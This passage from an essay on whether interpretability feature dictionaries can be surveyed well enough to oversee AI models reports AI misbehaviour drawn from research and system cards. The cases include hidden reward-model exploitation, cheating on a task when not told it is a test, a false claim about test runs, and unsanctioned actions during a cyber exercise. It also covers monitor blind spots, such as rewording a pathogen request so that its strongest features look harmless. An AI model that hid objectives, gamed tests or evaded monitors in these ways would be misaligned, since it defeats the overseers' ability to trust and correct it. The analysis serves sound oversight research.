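The philosopher Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Appel and Haken *had* surveyed the cases, with a computer's help. Mathematicians already depended on pencil, paper and printed tables of logarithms, and in his view a computer extends their means of surveying without changing what a proof is. Israel Krakowski went further and said that the computer itself had done the survey. According to Womack, Tymoczko answered that it wouldn't help to count computers as mathematicians. He thought we should treat them as tools, and that we would still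 have to say which tools give the same guarantees as traditional proofs.

Womack largely sides with Teller, and points out that we know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira 2017) quotes Appel's related point that worried readers could write a simple program of their own and repeat the check. The referees had used an independent program. People can therefore survey the method even though they can't survey every step the computer takes.

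Secco and Pereira also complain that Tymoczko used "survey" sometimes to mean checking every step and sometimes to mean taking in the whole proof. Following the philosopher Bassler, they call a proof *locally* surveyable if people can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if they can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof seems to fail only the local test, since a person can follow the argument that the 1,478 cases cover every possibility. A feature dictionary might fail both tests, because it may be too long to read, and even someone who had read it might not know whether its features account for everything the model does.

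### Forty-seven working years

If it takes ten seconds to read a label such as "sounds angry" and decide whether it is relevant to a question, one person would need about 94,000 hours to go through the 34 million features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. That is 47 years at 2,000 working hours a year, or about 17 years if the person skips the features that were never active in testing. The table shows the time for some other tasks at the same speed, assuming that 100 features are active on each token.

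| What someone reads | Number of items | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Active features on one token | 100 | 17 minutes |
| Active features in a transcript of 2,000 tokens | 200,000 | 556 hours |
| All labels in the dictionary | 34 million | 47 working years |
| All pairs of features | 6 × 10^14 | 800 million working years |

The pairs matter because two features can together have effects that neither has alone. Most pairs are probably never active together, and a single token with 100 active features has only 4,950 pairs. But someone still has to find out which of the 6 × 10^14 possible pairs ever occur. The transcript figure also covers only one layer, and a model may have dozens.

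Reading is this slow even though features describe each token much more briefly than the raw numbers do. Suppose an activation consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. Recording an active feature takes 25 bits for its index and perhaps 8 bits for its strength. (With 25 bits we can number 33.6 million features, the size that Templeton and colleagues rounded to 34 million.) A hundred active features then take 3,300 bits, about a twentieth as many.

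That comparison overstates the dictionary's savings because it ignores the reconstruction error and the size of the dictionary itself. Storing the directions of 33.6 million features, at 4,096 numbers each, takes about 2.2 trillion bits, or 275 gigabytes. The dictionary saves 62,236 bits per token, so it shortens the total description only after about 35 million tokens.

A shorter description is not always easier to understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses the philosopher Wilkenfeld's idea that understanding is closely related to compression. Someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can reproduce a long table of its later positions, and in that sense understands the table. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that a zip file also compresses its contents, and it isn't obvious that we understand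 the zip file better than the original.

A list of labelled features is easier to read than a zip file because each entry means something by itself, but the list is still too long to read in practice. For a transcript of 2,000 tokens, which takes a few minutes to read, the reader has 200,000 feature activations to look at instead of about 8 million raw numbers, and still needs more than three months of full-time work.

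### One list for a whole turn

Anthropic's interpretability team reported in June 2026 that even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern grammar or the choice of particular words. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson therefore tried averaging the activations over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation, and trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the averages. For a turn of 500 tokens with 100 active features each, this gives one list of 100 features instead of the usual 50,000 entries.

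They trained a dictionary of each kind on the middle layer of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95. An overseer would want to know that this answer was wrong. The strongest features in the turn-averaged dictionary concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, while those in the ordinary dictionary concerned digits and arithmetic.

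The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the lists. It picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with ordinary features and 74% of the time with turn-averaged ones. But when the task was to describe a turn completely, it preferred the turn-averaged features 77% of the time. Turn-averaged features lose details such as specific phrases, but they give readers a description of what happened that is short enough to read.

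Averaging a feature's activation over all the tokens in a turn weakens brief signals. A feature that is active on only one token in a turn of 1,000, with a strength of 50, averages 0.05. A feature with a strength of 1 on every token averages 1, which is twenty times as much. The method should therefore suit questions about the general character of a reply better than a search for one suspicious moment.

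### Finding a feature and ruling one out

People usually need only the dictionary entries relevant to their question. The company can search the labels for "angry" and "furious", or compare which features are active on angry and calm emails. The search may miss features with misleading labels, but the staff can test whatever it finds. If they find a nationality feature and show that it affects which emails the model forwards, they have learned something important, even if they never looked at the other features.

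Showing that a model has *no* feature of some kind is much harder. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Anthropic's researchers hoped that a complete list of features would one day make this possible, a hope they called *enumerative safety*. If people could go through everything a model represents and find nothing that corresponds to, say, deliberately deceiving someone, they would have grounds for confidence that it won't do so, even in untested situations.

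Ruling out rare dangerous features would require searching the whole list, because a random sample can miss them. Suppose someone reads 10,000 randomly chosen labels, which takes about 28 hours, and finds no dangerous ones. If a share p of all the labels is dangerous, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is still 5% when p is 0.0003. The reader therefore can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about 10,000 of the 34 million features are dangerous.

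The list of features would also have to be complete. Templeton and colleagues report that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Someone who inferred from the missing features that the model couldn't name the other boroughs would be wrong. A dangerous concept that rarely occurs in the training text could be missing from the dictionary in the same way.

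For the four-colour theorem, Appel and Haken could stop after checking 1,478 cases because they had proved that every possible counterexample contains one of them. Nobody has a comparable proof that everything a language model does depends on features in its dictionary. Reconstruction error and feature absorption, discussed earlier, are reasons to think that some of it doesn't, and reading the features faster would not solve this problem.

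Even a complete list of features might not reveal a dangerous behaviour. A sorting model could have harmless features for surnames, postal addresses and low-priority emails, connected so that customers from one country always wait longest. None of the features would have a label about discrimination. To find it, the company would have to examine how the features interact, which means returning to the 6 × 10^14 pairs.

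Overseers might save time by reading only the strongest features on each text, but rewording the text can change which features are strongest. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a request about growing a pathogen. The request's strongest features concerned pathogens at first, but after a small rewording they concerned workplace culture, and an overseer relying on them would have let the request through.

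One way to measure how rewording a sentence changes its features is to compare the 20 strongest features before and after. The score is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. In an autoencoder dictionary for GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym gave an average score of 0.37 across layers, roughly what two lists get if they share 11 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the score was 0.13, equivalent to fewer than five shared features. An autoencoder dictionary for Gemma 2 2B scored higher, with 0.78 for synonyms and 0.54 for rephrased sentences. The dictionaries may not be the only cause of these changes, since GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes.

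### Proving something about every input

Researchers have tried to avoid checking neural networks case by case, just as mathematicians prove theorems about all numbers without checking each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny models to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Anyone can establish a model's exact accuracy by running it on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs, without understanding how it works.

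To find a shorter proof, they studied how the models work. Each model has a single attention layer, which gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies the numbers it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

They used these facts to cut down the number of cases. For example, they proved that if a model is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related inputs with four. Proofs that used more of the explanation needed less computation but guaranteed less:

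| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Use part of the explanation | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Use all of it | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true. A proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out, even if the omitted parts do no harm in practice. Gross and colleagues found that proofs of similar length tended to give stronger guarantees for models that the explanation fitted more closely.

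Proof length and guaranteed accuracy can therefore be used together to test understanding. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend this test for any account of a network's mechanism. Researchers turn the account into a program that computes a lower bound on the model's performance, then check how high the bound is and how much computation it took. This test is stricter than asking whether a label fits some passages, because an account that merely sounds convincing doesn't help with the proof.

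The shorter proofs are still far too long to read. The one with 2^25 operations has about 34 million steps, as many as the large dictionary has features, so checking it by hand at ten seconds a step would also take 47 working years. The shortest would take about three years. But people can read part of each proof, the argument that if the computation gives a certain number, the model is at least that accurate. A computer does the rest. The same division of work made the four-colour proof acceptable to most mathematicians.

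So far, the method has not produced useful guarantees for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build the proofs from a *crosscoder*, a dictionary whose features each span several layers. The proof sets a limit on the error after each layer:

limit after the layer = K × (limit before it) + t

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, and t is the error that the features add at that layer. If K is 2 and t is 0.01, and the error starts at zero, the limit on the error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2^10 − 1), or about 10. The real errors might mostly cancel out, but the limit has to hold even if they don't. With current crosscoders, the limits for single MLP layers are informative, but the final limit is too large to show anything about a whole model.

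Features are hard to survey partly because they interact. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a neuron's input and another subtracts 2. The neuron outputs its total input, or zero if the total is negative, so here it outputs 1. Calculating each feature's effect separately and adding the results would give 3 + 0 = 3. A description that treats features as independent can make this mistake at any neuron that receives input from several features.

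*Interactions between crosscoder features* also describes a way to reduce these interactions. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at each neuron normally accounted for 30% of the features' total effect there. Adding a penalty during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance with the penalty, compared with 10% without it. If this works for larger models, researchers will need to examine far fewer pairs of features.

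Ladner and Althoff prove a narrower result about rewordings of one sentence. If each of ten words has five possible versions, the sentence has nearly ten million. They define a region that contains the activations for all these versions and calculate the largest reconstruction error possible inside it, so they don't have to test each one. They then retrained a GPT-2 dictionary to reduce this maximum error, which fell by about 90%. But they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 strongest features would remain among the strongest after rewording. Their method also examines each layer separately, because it can't yet follow the region through the whole model.

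### Would more readers help?

If one person needs 47 years to read a dictionary of features, 47 people can read it in one year. The length of the list is therefore a source of practical opacity. Eight billion people could even get through every pair of features in about 200 hours each, but they could not check a run of the ICON climate model in their lifetimes.

Human readers make mistakes too. According to Secco and Pereira, Appel recalled that at an early talk about the four-colour proof, listeners over forty couldn't believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty couldn't believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was correct.

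A larger problem is that each reader sees only part of the list. Beisbart discusses the philosopher Imbert's point that experts from several fields can build and run a simulation that none of them understands as a whole. If one reader finds a feature for surnames and another finds one for low-priority emails, neither has a reason to suspect discrimination. Dividing the work helps people check the entries, but someone still has to work out what the entries mean together.

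A hierarchy could make that easier. If each heading has ten subheadings, eight levels are enough to sort 34 million features. Someone looking for a particular feature then has to read only about 80 headings, which takes less than 15 minutes. Features do fall into groups that make sense to people, such as the groups of interacting features reported in *Interactions between crosscoder features*. But a feature in the wrong group is hard to find. If the sorting is right 99% of the time at each level, about 8% of the features, or more than 2.5 million, end up in the wrong place. That may not matter to someone looking for a useful example, but it would undermine a claim that some kind of feature is absent.

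AI agents are probably the most promising readers, which can read a label in less than ten seconds. They might still leave people with a lot to check. An agent that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless labels would raise about 34,000 false alarms, and a person spending ten minutes on each would need almost three years to check them all.

Teller might say that such an agent only extends our means of surveying, as a table of logarithms does. But Womack trusts the computer more than Simon because Appel and Haken's program followed rules that people had written and could inspect. Nobody wrote the rules by which a language model classifies a label as dangerous, so the model is more like Simon.

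How much this matters depends on what the agent reports. If it flags a particular feature, people can test that feature themselves. But if it reports finding nothing dangerous after reading all 34 million labels, they have no feature to test. They could plant some known dangerous features in the list and see how many the agent finds, though the ones they didn't plant may be harder to recognise. Searching with an AI agent can therefore reduce opacity when the agent finds a dangerous feature, but relying on its report that there are none comes close to relocating the opacity to the agent.

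### A person and a machine as one knower

Krakowski's reply to Tymoczko suggests a way around this problem. Opacity is relative to an agent, so we could count a person and a computer together as one agent. Because the computer can store every label and look up any of them instantly, the pair would know the whole dictionary even if the person had read almost none of it.

That makes transparency too easy to achieve. If storing information in a machine were enough, we could redefine the knower as the company plus its sorting model, and the pair would already "know" every weight and activation. But the people at the company who have to rely on the model would be no closer to explaining why it forwarded an email.

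A more modest version of the idea treats the dictionary of features as a reference work. Notebooks and reference works help us know things because we can find what we need in them and have reasons to trust them. A searchable dictionary could likewise help a person know much more about a model, provided that the search finds the right features and the person can use them to answer new questions. *Epistemic Value of Proof* similarly argues that formal correctness in mathematics is secondary to the goals for which mathematicians want proofs. A computer's certificate may establish that the company's model is accurate on 95% of emails without showing how the model treats angry customers.

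All this assumes that there is something people could understand with the right tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise, meaning deal successfully with new inputs. They argue that without it, trying to explain networks by their mechanisms is hopeless. If the principle is false, some of the opacity is essential, and extra readers or better search won't remove it.

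The evidence so far is mixed. The tiny models that pick the largest number use a method that is easy to understand, and so are parts of larger models, such as the step from Dallas to Texas. But researchers tend to publish the mechanisms they succeed in explaining, so these examples may not be typical. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, people could understand a network's main algorithm and still be unable to prove that the rest of the network won't interfere with it.

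People's concepts can also change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that the best explanation depends on which concepts its audience already has and what they want to use it for. A feature that looks meaningless today might make sense to someone who has learned a new concept from the model, just as a chess beginner learns to see a weak pawn structure. Some opacity that seems essential may therefore be practical.

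Even if the principle is true, it doesn't provide enumerative safety, because it covers only the algorithms a network uses to generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that networks also memorise answers and rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb. A sorting model might have an elegant and fully understandable method for nearly every email and a memorised exception for one customer's name. Understanding the method would give the company no reason to expect the exception.

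## What have features contributed to the oversight of real models?

Features can help overseers who haven't surveyed the whole model, but only if they reveal something important that easier methods would miss. To detect angry emails, for example, the company's staff can label a few hundred by hand and train a *probe*, a simple classifier applied directly to the sorting model's activations.

### Features against simpler tools

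The usual kind of probe learns one weight for each number in the activation a and computes

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B for 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They then trained the same kind of classifier on the feature strengths from a sparse autoencoder. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, report that the features added no predictive power. This was true even when there were few examples, when some of the examples had wrong labels, and when one answer was much rarer than the other.

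Peng and colleagues suggest that features do worse because they contain less information. The autoencoder computes them from the activation, so they can't add information, and the reconstruction error shows that they lose some. But a representation with less information can still be easier to learn from. If a dictionary has a good feature for anger, twenty labelled emails might be enough to identify it, while a probe on the activation has to fit thousands of weights. The tests with few examples found no such advantage for features.

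AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compared methods on 500 concepts in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder detected the concepts less well than four simpler methods, including logistic regression (the formula above) and asking a language model whether a text contained the concept. To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model a question such as "where should I visit today?" and a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and a language model judged whether the answer was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Strengthening the feature that best predicted the concept worked less well than asking for the concept in the prompt or training the model on examples.

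In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from using sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and announced that it would give research on them a lower priority. The company still released a new set of them, Gemma Scope 2, later that year.

The steering result may partly reflect how the researchers chose the features. Arad and colleagues replied that autoencoders are good for steering "if you select the right features". A feature that predicts a concept well may be the wrong one to strengthen, as the two "green" features showed. Poor feature choice can't explain the detection results, because the classifiers could use every feature in the dictionary.

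### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that these results concern only tasks like detection and steering, where researchers already know which concept they are interested in. They see a dictionary's advantage as its ability to suggest concepts nobody had thought of. To train a probe for anger, by contrast, the company's staff must first suspect that anger matters.

Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes readers click on news headlines. They trained an autoencoder on lists of numbers that represent whole headlines, selected the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than several others, including asking a language model for ideas, and human raters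 found its hypotheses more helpful. In another study, Tjuatja and Neubig used an autoencoder to compare two language models and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".

An unreliable feature does less damage when researchers use it to form hypotheses than when they use it as a detector. The "starts with S" feature is a poor detector because it misses "short", but a researcher can still get from it the idea that first letters might matter, then test that idea on every word.

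The distinction fits the published results well, but Peng and colleagues already knew those results when they drew it. The same five researchers also wrote the headline study. Overseers worry most about problems that a model hides, and neither clicks nor archaic spellings resemble those. A fairer test of the distinction is to search for something that other people have hidden.

### A hidden objective

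In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to discover it. The objective concerned the *reward model*, a program that scores a model's answers during training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first read invented documents about a supposed Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models share. One was for recipes that include chocolate, and another was against advising people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. To win the game, an investigator had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting errors in reward models, so noticing a single preference, such as the one for chocolate, was not enough.

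In the earlier studies, the investigators who succeeded depended on access to the training data. In one, Bricken and other researchers had an AI agent attempt the task using a dictionary of features. The agent could succeed when the dictionary's training data included the invented documents, but it failed when they were left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that the dictionary served as a complicated search engine for incriminating text.

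In 2026, they repeated the task with a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder, both trained only on general text. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the original game. With the natural language autoencoder, the agent could find the objective without access to the training data. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the experiment. Its features revealed individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

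This case is difficult for Peng and colleagues' distinction, because the investigator was looking for an unknown concept, which dictionaries are supposed to be good at finding. The distinction can survive if we add that a dictionary can help its users find a concept they haven't thought of only if the concept is common enough in the dictionary's training data. This seriously limits overseers, because the behaviour they most want to discover may be rare.

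The natural language autoencoder also had limited success. According to noqta.tn, a website that reported on the study, agents using one identified the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for the alternatives.

The researchers also had help that an auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack. They trained the autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular preferences but not reward models. Features therefore did contribute to this success, by indicating which layer to use, but only because people had already identified the model's bias.

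The autoencoder's verbaliser was a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the Oxford study. When it described a chocolate recipe as an example of "known reward model biases", it might have been using what it had learned about the study rather than information in the activation. This hardly matters for the game, since the knowledge came from the investigated model either way, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know what that model was representing when it wrote the recipe.

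An AI agent did the reading in this experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded whether the agent's report was right. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports themselves and adjusted Claude's grading instructions until its grades matched theirs. People had planted the objective, so the answer could also be checked independently, which is not possible in a real audit.

Internal evidence wasn't always the most effective, either. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. The natural language autoencoder gave no advantage in that condition. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, apparently because they expected the problem to come from the later stage and searched mainly there.

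### English questions, Russian answers

Anthropic's researchers also used these tools on a model with a problem that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced descriptions of the activations in five such conversations and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. Mentions of the eventual reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while mentions of other languages stayed near zero.

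In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue to Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that some training examples combined a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

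In this case, people drew a conclusion from the descriptions, and the training data confirmed it independently. The faulty examples would still be there even if half the descriptions were invented. This reduces opacity by the definition used earlier, because the conclusion no longer depends on the tool that suggested it. But the strange replies were visible without looking inside the model, and an engineer could have guessed the cause and written a simple program to find prompts whose replies were in a different language. The descriptions made the right guess easier, but nobody has measured by how much.

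Features played a more direct part in a second case. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The feature descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result, rather than being dishonest about the tool's output.

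An attribution graph supported this explanation. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it used both its own earlier result and the tool's, but relied more on its own. The graph is useful evidence because it comes from a different method.

Overseers could have tested part of the explanation through behaviour alone, by giving the model problems too hard for it to solve without the tool and checking whether it then reported the tool's wrong answers. That experiment wouldn't show what happened in the original conversation, though. The graph confirms that the model computed the answer early. The descriptions also mentioned deception at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, but the graph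 doesn't confirm that interpretation.

### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is having an affair and is going to have the model replaced. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario".

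To measure this kind of suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had a language model read the description of the activation at each token. They counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed suspicion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced it. noqta.tn reports rates of about 16% for tests that tempted the model to write destructive code, 26% for a coding benchmark and less than 1% for real conversations with users.

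The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens. If 1% of descriptions mention a test, and they do so independently of one another, the share of transcripts that count as suspicious is

1 − 0.99^50 = 39%

With ten tokens per transcript it would be only about 10%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the choice was arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons. Their estimate of the error rate is also rough, because it comes from just 50 transcripts of ordinary programming work. The method flagged two of these, both about designing evaluations, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%.

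The researchers could not directly observe what the model believed, so they checked whether their measure changed when the belief should have changed. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in every case, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. When they added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations, measured suspicion rose. This second check is less independent than it seems, because the descriptions are meant to reflect what is in the activations, and the researchers had just added that direction to them.

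The measure also missed suspicion that the model had expressed openly. On the blackmail test, it found fewer suspicious transcripts than simply reading the model's words did. The model voiced its suspicion in a small part of a long answer, and even the descriptions for the tokens next to that part didn't mention a test.

With access to a model's internals, researchers can also suppress its suspicion that it is being tested and see what it does without that suspicion. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour. Telling a model in the prompt that it isn't being tested would be a poor substitute, since the remark might itself arouse suspicion.

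However, the experimenters didn't need a dictionary for this. They computed the difference between the model's activations on a prompt with a statement that the model was being tested and on a similar prompt without one. This fits Peng and colleagues' distinction, since a simple comparison can provide the direction once people know which concept they want to change.

Behaviour alone can also reveal much about whether a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment with a programming task that offered an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced cheating by Claude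 Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

This was a quick experiment on a single task, as peralice stresses. It shows, without evidence from the model's internals, that telling the model about a test changes its behavior. It can't show how often the model suspects a test when nobody has mentioned one, which is what the internal measure is meant to estimate.

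### What recent system cards use

AI companies publish *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before releasing it. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company used evidence from inside the model to monitor it during training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers also estimated which features most influenced the model's output.

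A probe might have detected manipulation just as well, since manipulation was a known concept to search for, but few people would have thought to train one for guilt. Features also take much less compute to use than written descriptions. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token transcript would take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and suggest that sparse autoencoders and probes might need little enough compute to apply throughout training.

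Nevertheless, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, replaced features with written descriptions of activations in the corresponding part. An investigator based on Claude read transcripts alongside these descriptions and looked for places where the two differed. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and claimed that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had no way to run the program, so anyone reading the transcript could see that the claim was false. The descriptions also indicated that the model represented the results as invented, which would make the claim a lie rather than a mistake. No other method confirmed this, and the descriptions might reflect the describing model's own inference from the conversation.

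In some cases the model also reasoned at length about whether to do something harmful, but the descriptions suggested that it had already decided. If this is correct, it is a more useful finding, because overseers would know that the reasoning they read had not influenced the decision. They could test this without descriptions by cutting the reasoning short at different points and asking the model to act. If it did the same thing every time, the reasoning probably made no difference.

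The investigator, the describing model and the model under study were all Claude models. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour 0.1 points more leniently on a ten-point scale when the culprit was identified as Claude. This bias is unlikely to have had much effect on its own. A blind spot shared by all three models would be harder to measure, because it would not show up in any of their reports.

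By November, Anthropic was using similar readings to compare models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which gives the share of audit transcripts where the readings linked the model's suspicion that it was being tested to a choice it made. The share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card doesn't report whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Overseers need this information to correct their other test results. From the share alone, they can learn that many of those results may be misleading, but not what the model would have done in real use.

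### When an audit finds nothing

Ruling out a serious problem is harder than finding one, as it is with features in a dictionary. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and they use an investigator that finds such objectives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is still

(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) = 8.6%

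Nineteen attempts would have a 95% chance of finding an existing objective at least once if they were independent, but attempts that all use the same tool are not. In the auditing game, an investigator with descriptions from the wrong layer might have failed every time, and repeating the investigation would only have made people more confident in a false conclusion.

For the September card, the investigator read only transcripts that Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. This is a sensible way to use an expensive method, but it can only explain problems that have left some visible trace. It would miss a hidden objective that had not yet affected the model's behaviour.

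Tests of behaviour can reveal serious problems after a company has published its own assessment. In June 2026, Anthropic reported internal evidence that Claude Mythos 5 knew some of its actions were transgressive while taking them. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published the results of a hacking exercise in which it gave the model internet access and switched off some of the model's usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

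The institute's results don't show that the internal methods failed, because it tested the model under different conditions and the June card already contained a warning. But the warning gave no indication of how often the model would act this way or what it would do with access to real systems. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

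Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also draws on much more than evidence from the models' internals to argue that its models are very unlikely to have a severe and general misalignment that nobody has noticed. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessments. It lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The internal measure that might reveal such suspicions has already missed some that a model stated in words.

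## Is reliability enough if some opacity remains?

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models doesn't depend on fully explaining what happens inside them. Some philosophers think such an argument can be good enough. People learn a great deal by methods they can't explain, such as eyesight. Durán and Formanek argue that scientists can gain knowledge from an opaque simulation if they have good evidence that it is reliable. They call this view computational reliabilism.

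### Reasons to trust a simulation

The view adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that people are right to hold a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. The drinker doesn't need to know how the machine works.

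On Goldman's theory, the drinker doesn't need evidence that the machine is reliable either, as long as it is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter, because they want scientists to be able to defend the checks their trust depends on. For example, scientists can't trust the results of a simulation that is supposed to start from random positions if the program that generates those positions produces a pattern. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks should end.

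Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence. *Verification and validation* check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements of the world. *Robustness analysis* checks whether models with different assumptions agree. Scientists can also consider the past successes and failures of the techniques they use, and the judgment of experts. Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation stronger evidence than expert judgment. But climate scientists have too little data to validate their models fully, so they have to depend heavily on experts.

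One of their examples is a comparison by Ajelli and colleagues of two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One simulation followed individual people, using detailed population data. The other divided the country into cells and assumed that people within a cell mixed evenly. The predicted peak times were very close, but 5% to 10% more of the population was infected in the simulation with even mixing. The researchers had expected such a difference and could explain it by the mixing assumption. They therefore had good reason to trust the predicted timing, though comparing the simulations couldn't reveal mistakes in the starting conditions, which both shared.

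### When a good record isn't enough

Durán (2025) has since extended computational reliabilism to machine learning. The company's staff can validate their sorting model without looking inside it, by sorting a thousand emails themselves and comparing their results with the model's. If they only want to know how often the model forwards the right emails, this is enough, and a dictionary of features would add little.

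Humphreys objected that a good success rate can hide rare but serious errors. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates the objection with a program that identifies crime suspects from their faces. If the program picks out one innocent person, its success rate hardly changes, but Humphreys thinks the error may still be a reason to stop calling it reliable. Overseers of AI systems worry about this kind of error, such as a single act of sabotage by a model that completes its other 999,999 tasks honestly and so has an almost perfect record.

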